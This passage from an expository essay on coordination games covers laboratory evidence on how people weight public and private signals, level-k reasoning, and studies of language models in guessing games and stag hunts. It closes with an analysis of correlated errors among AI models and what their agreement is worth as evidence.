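The measure of success is also strict, since the whole group counts as failing if one agent acts differently from the rest. When each agent has six neighbours, the sufficient β rises from 4.1 for 14 agents to 7.6 for 1,000. A large team in which a few members err at any moment would score close to zero, even if nearly all its members were working on the task together.

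## How people and language models play these games

The agents in Wang and colleagues' stag hunt deviate from their best replies at random, but people deviate more systematically, and economists have measured how far.

### The river game in a laboratory

Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, had 288 people in Strasbourg, mostly students, play the two-player game for money in 18 sessions of 16. In every round, a computer paired the participants at random and drew a state between 50 and 450 for each pair. Both players saw the same reading of the state, and each also saw a private one. Every reading was within 10 of the state, and all errors in that range were equally likely. After each round, the players learned the state, their partner's action and their own payoff.

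These errors are uniform instead of normal, but the best estimate of the state is still the midpoint of the two readings, so the equilibrium rule from the river example applies and puts a weight of 1/(2 − r) on the public signal. The table compares this weight with the weights participants used. Where r was above zero, the participants' weights come from the second half of the rounds.

| Coordination weight r | Equilibrium weight on public signal | Observed, 12 main sessions | Observed, 6 control sessions |
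|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.52 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 (limit as r rises to 1) | 0.77 | 0.82 |

When only accuracy counted, participants weighted the two readings about equally, as they should. At r = ½, the equilibrium rule adds 17 percentage points to the weight on the public signal. Participants added 6 points in the main sessions and 4 in the control sessions. Given Ines's readings of 400 and 440, the average participant in the main sessions would publish 417.6. The best estimate is 420, and the equilibrium figure is 413.3. At r = ¼, participants' behaviour was hard to distinguish from that of people who cared only about accuracy.

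People therefore give public signals more weight than accuracy justifies, but much less than equilibrium predicts. Participants' weights did not move towards the equilibrium over 20 or 30 rounds at these values of r. Hüning and Meub (2016), in *Optimal Public Information Dissemination*, cite a separate laboratory test by Dale and Morgan that also found a weaker overreaction than the theory predicts.

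At r = 1, a pair earns the maximum of 100 points every time if both players ignore their private readings and choose the common one. Only one group of eight learned to do this fully. The others kept giving their private readings some weight, although these could only move the partners' choices apart. In some control sessions, participants also played with private readings alone. Each could have expected about 33 points per round if both had chosen their own readings, but they averaged 10. About one participant per session asked why the computer would not accept 0 or 50, apparently looking for a round number both players could settle on.

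### A few rounds of thinking

*Level-k* models explain such behaviour by supposing that people think about one another for only a few rounds. In Cornand and Heinemann's version, a level-1 player ignores her partner and chooses her best estimate of the state. A player at any higher level assumes that her partner is one level below her and chooses the best reply. In the river example, a level-1 player publishes 420, a level-2 player 415 and a level-3 player 413.75. Ines went through the same figures as she worked towards 413.3.

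In the Strasbourg game, suppose a player at level k gives the public signal a weight of b_k. Her partner at the next level expects her private reading to equal the midpoint of his own two readings, so half of the weight she puts on it goes to the public signal in his forecast. His best reply works out as

b_(k+1) = ½ + ½ r b_k

Starting from b_1 = ½ gives the following weights.

| Coordination weight r | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Equilibrium |
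|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.570 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.656 | 0.664 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 1 |

At r = ¼ and r = ½, nearly every group's average lay between levels 1 and 2. An even mix of the two levels would give 0.56 at r = ½, the same as in the main sessions. When only matching counted, most control groups passed level 2, and five of the twelve passed level 3.

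The experiment can show that people stop short of level 2, but it could hardly distinguish level 3 from equilibrium, because their weights differ by only 0.01 at r = ½. The levels are further apart when agents care more about matching and have better private signals. If r and γ were both 0.9, the weight on the public signal would be 0.10 at level 1, 0.18 at level 2, 0.25 at level 3 and 0.53 in equilibrium.

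### Mistaken beliefs about beliefs

Participants might instead have reasoned without limit from wrong ideas about what others believed. To check, Cornand and Heinemann asked them to estimate both the state and their partner's estimate of it. The correct weight on the common reading when estimating the partner's estimate is 0.75. Participants gave it only 0.57 in the control sessions, where they answered before playing any matching game, and 0.72 in the main sessions, where they answered after 40 or more rounds of play.

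Cornand and Heinemann then calculated how each group would have played if its members had held these beliefs and otherwise reasoned perfectly. In the control sessions, the mistaken beliefs would have lowered the average weight on the public signal at r = ½ from 0.67 to 0.59, but the actual weight was 0.54. In the main sessions with the same r, the beliefs would have barely lowered the weight, but it was actually 0.56. Misjudging others' beliefs can therefore explain some of the shortfall among beginners but almost none of it among players who had practised. The journal version, *Measuring agents’ reaction to private and public information in games* (2013), still emphasises this mistake.

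People may also fail to notice public signals. In *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition*, Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019) studied players who choose what information to acquire. They attribute the weak reaction to public disclosures partly to limited reasoning and partly to inattention.

### How shallow reasoning changes the value of a bulletin

Agents who stop at level 2 rely less on the public signal, so they are less exposed to the harm that Morris and Shin found. In the large population, they give the signal a weight of (1 − γ)(1 + rγ), and the average squared miss is

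L = [γ + r²γ²(1 − γ)] / τ_x

The first part is the miss they would have if they published their best estimates, and the second is the amount added by moving towards the public signal. A more precise public signal lowers γ and reduces the first part by more than it can raise the second, so the group always gains. Cornand and Heinemann reach the same conclusion. The average squared misses for the forecasters with r = ¾ and a gauge error of 10 centimetres are as follows.

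| Bulletin's precision relative to a gauge | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bulletin | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/40 | 99 | 101 | 116 |
| 1/8 | 94 | 103 | 133 |
| 1/2 | 75 | 85 | 100 |

If people reason one step further, to level 3, the harm returns in a mild form. A very imprecise bulletin is then worse than none if r is above about 0.62. The reassuring result therefore holds only if people stop at level 2 when r is above ½ and the public signal is much less precise than the private ones, conditions that the Strasbourg experiment did not test.

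According to *The predominant role of signal precision in experimental beauty contest*, people in the laboratory respond to changes in precision in the right direction but too weakly, and this weak response affects how they weight signals more than the wish to coordinate does. They will therefore give an imprecise public signal too much weight, which could leave a group further from the truth even if its members hardly think about one another.

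A central bank that worries about overreaction can tell only some people what it knows, or tell everyone in vaguer terms. Hüning and Meub cite a laboratory comparison by Baeriswyl and Cornand in which the two approaches worked equally well. In their own theoretical model, people who miss an announcement hear about it later, for example through the press. Those who hear it first expect the news to spread, so they rely on it more than they would if it stayed within their group. Hüning and Meub suspect that this effect is weaker in practice, because people in social learning experiments give too much weight to their own information and learn too little from what others do.

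### A signal with no information in it

Battiston and Harrison (2023), in *Believe it or Not*, isolated the coordinating role of a public signal by using one that carried no information about payoffs. Players in networks of four repeatedly chose between two assets. Each player earned a personal base value between 0 and 5, which depended on the asset she chose, plus 5 for each other member who chose the same asset. Before choosing, everyone saw a random signal that pointed to one of the assets. Economists call such a signal a *sunspot* because it can affect an economy only if people expect it to.

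If all four players follow the signal, each earns 17.5 on average. If each ignores it and picks the asset with the higher base value for her, the average is 11.5. Following the signal is much better for everyone, provided the others follow it too.

Participants could also see what their neighbours in the network had chosen. Battiston and Harrison found that general information about others' past behaviour made coordination worse, apparently because it distracted players from the signal. Coordination improved when a message pointed out that players could use the signal to coordinate. Groups followed the signal more as they gained experience, and players with more connections had more influence on whether their group coordinated. Players therefore needed a reason to think that others would act on the signal, as well as the public signal itself.

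### Language models in the guessing game

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether language models reason in levels. The study used six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all small by current standards. One of the games was Nagel's guessing game with p = ⅔. In this game, the lowest-level player guesses 50, the middle of the range, and the next two levels guess 33.3 and 22.2. The average guess in Nagel's experiment was 36.7.

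This game provides only weak evidence for Teo's conclusion that a model's size determines its level. Guesses fell steadily with size only when Teo left out two of the six models, and even then at only three of the five temperatures. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching this order. One of the models left out, with 3 billion parameters, guessed about 0.9 when compressed to four bits per parameter and 44.5 when compressed to eight.

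The other was the largest model, which guessed 44.4 at every temperature. This is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, the highest guess that survives two rounds of elimination in Nagel's game. It doesn't match any of the levels that start from 50. The model's answers are equally consistent with stopping that elimination argument after two steps and with having seen the number in a textbook.

The claim that the models are *static* is based on a second game. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor with fewer tokens. People give about half their tokens at first, then 0.91 fewer each round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average, regardless of model size. Even when told which round was last, the largest model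 contributed its usual amount in that round at four of the five temperatures, although nobody could reward or punish it afterwards.

The largest model did react to others when Teo told it the other players' average contribution outright. It gave between 0.47 and 0.70 more tokens for each extra token from the others, about as much as people do. It also gave more when the game had no fixed end. Teo suggests that a model retrieves a way of playing that suits the kind of game and then keeps to it, without revising its beliefs during play. This may not hold for more capable models, because in a benchmark Teo cites, such models did stop cooperating in the last round.

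Copies of one model version also vary less than people do. They mostly gave the same one or two guesses, while people's guesses reflect a mixture of reasoning levels. Raising the temperature only spread the copies' guesses around the same point. Combining different versions and settings came closer to the human range.

### What people expect from language models

A player who wants to match or outguess a language model must predict how it will play. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the guessing game in groups of three. The students guessed 29 on average against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 on average, and many of these chose zero, explaining that they expected the models to reason well or, more surprisingly,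 to cooperate.

The students were wrong about these opponents. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both now very old models, guessed 50, the answer of a player who does not reason about others at all. The mistake did not affect who won, because any guess below 50 would have beaten the models.

The students also could not have known which way to adjust for other models. Teo cites a later study by Alekseenko and colleagues in which more capable models guessed around 18, far below what people chose. Language models can therefore differ from one another at least as much as a beginner differs from an experienced player.

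### A stag hunt with reversed reports

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, tested whether language models can coordinate when some of their messages are false. The agents played a stag hunt in groups of two, three or five. They took turns to announce "stag" or "hare", and each could read all earlier announcements. Those who chose stag earned 4 each if at least M agents chose it, and nothing otherwise. Those who chose hare always earned 2.

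Each group consisted of copies of one of seven models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek V3.2, ERNIE 5.0, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In most groups, a program secretly reversed some agents' choices. If one of these agents chose stag, the others read "hare" with a made-up reason, and the program also counted the choice as hare when it calculated payoffs.

The main results come from groups of five in which at least three agents had to choose stag for the hunt to succeed. When the program reversed one agent's choice, 97 per cent of rounds succeeded. When it reversed four agents' choices, only 12 per cent did, although at least three agents had originally chosen stag in 78 per cent of those rounds. Most of the drop therefore came from the reversals themselves rather than from what the agents chose. For example, if all five agents choose stag and the program reverses four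 of those choices, only one stag choice is left and the hunt fails.

The agents' own choices deteriorated more gradually. Liu and colleagues had no groups of five without reversals, so the full effect on those choices is unknown. The agents appeared to respond to what they read. Those who had seen only stag announcements were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag than those who had seen only hare announcements.

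Liu and colleagues tested whether the agents followed a threshold strategy by comparing them with a simple cutoff rule. With these payoffs, stag is worth choosing if the probability that enough others choose it is at least one half. The rule assumes that each of the other agents independently chooses stag with a probability equal to the share of stag announcements so far. For a group of five, the rule gives the following cutoffs.

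| Agents who must choose stag | Choose stag if the share of stag announcements is at least |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.84 |

Across all group sizes, the rule matched 83 per cent of 2,852 choices by agents whose reports were not reversed. Two versions of the rule that also used information from earlier rounds matched about 85 per cent. The match rate was 86 to 96 per cent for several language models, but only about 62 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

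These rates do not show that the models calculate a cutoff, because an agent that always chose stag would also match the rule most of the time in groups where most announcements were stag. The instructions also encouraged stag, since they gave each agent the goal of helping the group coordinate on the best equilibrium. A person given the same instructions in a laboratory would probably choose stag more often too.

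### A test that is still missing

Neither game measures how much weight a language model gives to private versus public evidence. The guessing game has no unknown state, and in the stag hunt the agents know the payoffs exactly and all read the same record. No published experiment appears to give language models private and public signals about a state and reward them for matching both the state and one another.

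Cornand and Heinemann's design could be used with language models after few changes. An experimenter could give each model two readings and the payoff formula, repeat this over many rounds, and estimate the weights from the models' answers. Values of r and γ near 0.9 would make the levels of reasoning much easier to distinguish than the Strasbourg values did. A model that had memorised the equilibrium formula might apply it correctly without forming any expectation about its partner. To detect this, the experimenter could tell the model that its partner always publishes its raw private reading. The best reply would then be the model's best estimate of the state, not the equilibrium figure.

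Such a test would measure how models use signals whose errors the experimenter controls. Outside the laboratory, models also make their own errors, and different models often make the same ones.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. Pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Some of these pairs were closely related, such as two versions of Llama that agreed on 97 per cent of the questions both missed. Others had no publicly known connection, such as a model from Google and one from the company Writer that agreed on 99.9 per cent of the questions both missed. Those questions made up about a fifth of the test. More accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong.

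More recent results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right 70 per cent of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 95 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a vote could not identify which one.

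The paper concludes that no method of combining the answers without outside information can recover what the group knows. The evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, because a simple majority vote is only one such method. DarkForest's reliability weights beat a majority vote, though they depend on problems with known answers.

Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The sample is small, and for at least one pair the overlap could have been due to chance.

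Some of this shared error may come from mistakes in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree with one another and all be marked wrong. If 2 per cent of a test's official answers are mistaken, they account for at most a fifteenth of the recorded errors of a model that scores 70 per cent, but could account for two-fifths of the errors of one that scores 95 per cent. This would make accurate models look more correlated than they are, and may explain part of the pattern across the leaderboards.

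### What agreement among similar models is worth

The formula for partly shared signals shows why such agreement is weak evidence. Suppose several models each forecast the river's crest. Each forecast contains a shared error with variance κ², perhaps from training on the same flawed records, and an individual error with variance ξ². If n models forecast independently and someone averages their figures, the error variance of the average is

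κ² + ξ²/n

Adding more models reduces only the second part. How close the forecasts are to each other is evidence about ξ² but not about κ², because the shared error cancels when one forecast is subtracted from another.

If ten models each forecast the crest with a standard error of 20 centimetres and their errors are independent, any two forecasts typically differ by 28 centimetres, and the average of all ten is typically off by about 6. If four-fifths of the error variance is shared, the forecasts agree more closely, typically differing by only 13 centimetres, but their average is typically off by 18, almost three times as much.

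None of this requires a motive to coordinate, but rewarding models for matching, as ECON does, could reinforce a mistake they already share.

On questions with a fixed set of answers, how strongly agreement between two models supports an answer depends on how often both are wrong and how often they then choose the same wrong answer. Suppose two models are each right 80 per cent of the time on questions with four options. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both are right on 64 per cent of questions and share a wrong answer on 1.3 per cent, so when they agree they are right 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose each model is just as accurate, but both are wrong on 15 per cent of questions and then pick the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, as in the Colombian test. Both are right on 75 per cent of questions and share a wrong answer on 13 per cent,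 so when they agree they are right 85 per cent of the time, only 5 percentage points more than one model alone.

A different source of evidence can improve a forecast more than many extra models. In the second group of forecasters, going from ten models to a thousand would reduce the typical miss of the average from 18.1 to 17.9 centimetres. Adding a single river gauge to the ten models would reduce it to 13.4, even if the gauge had a standard error of 20 centimetres and so was no more accurate than one of the models, because its error would be independent of theirs.
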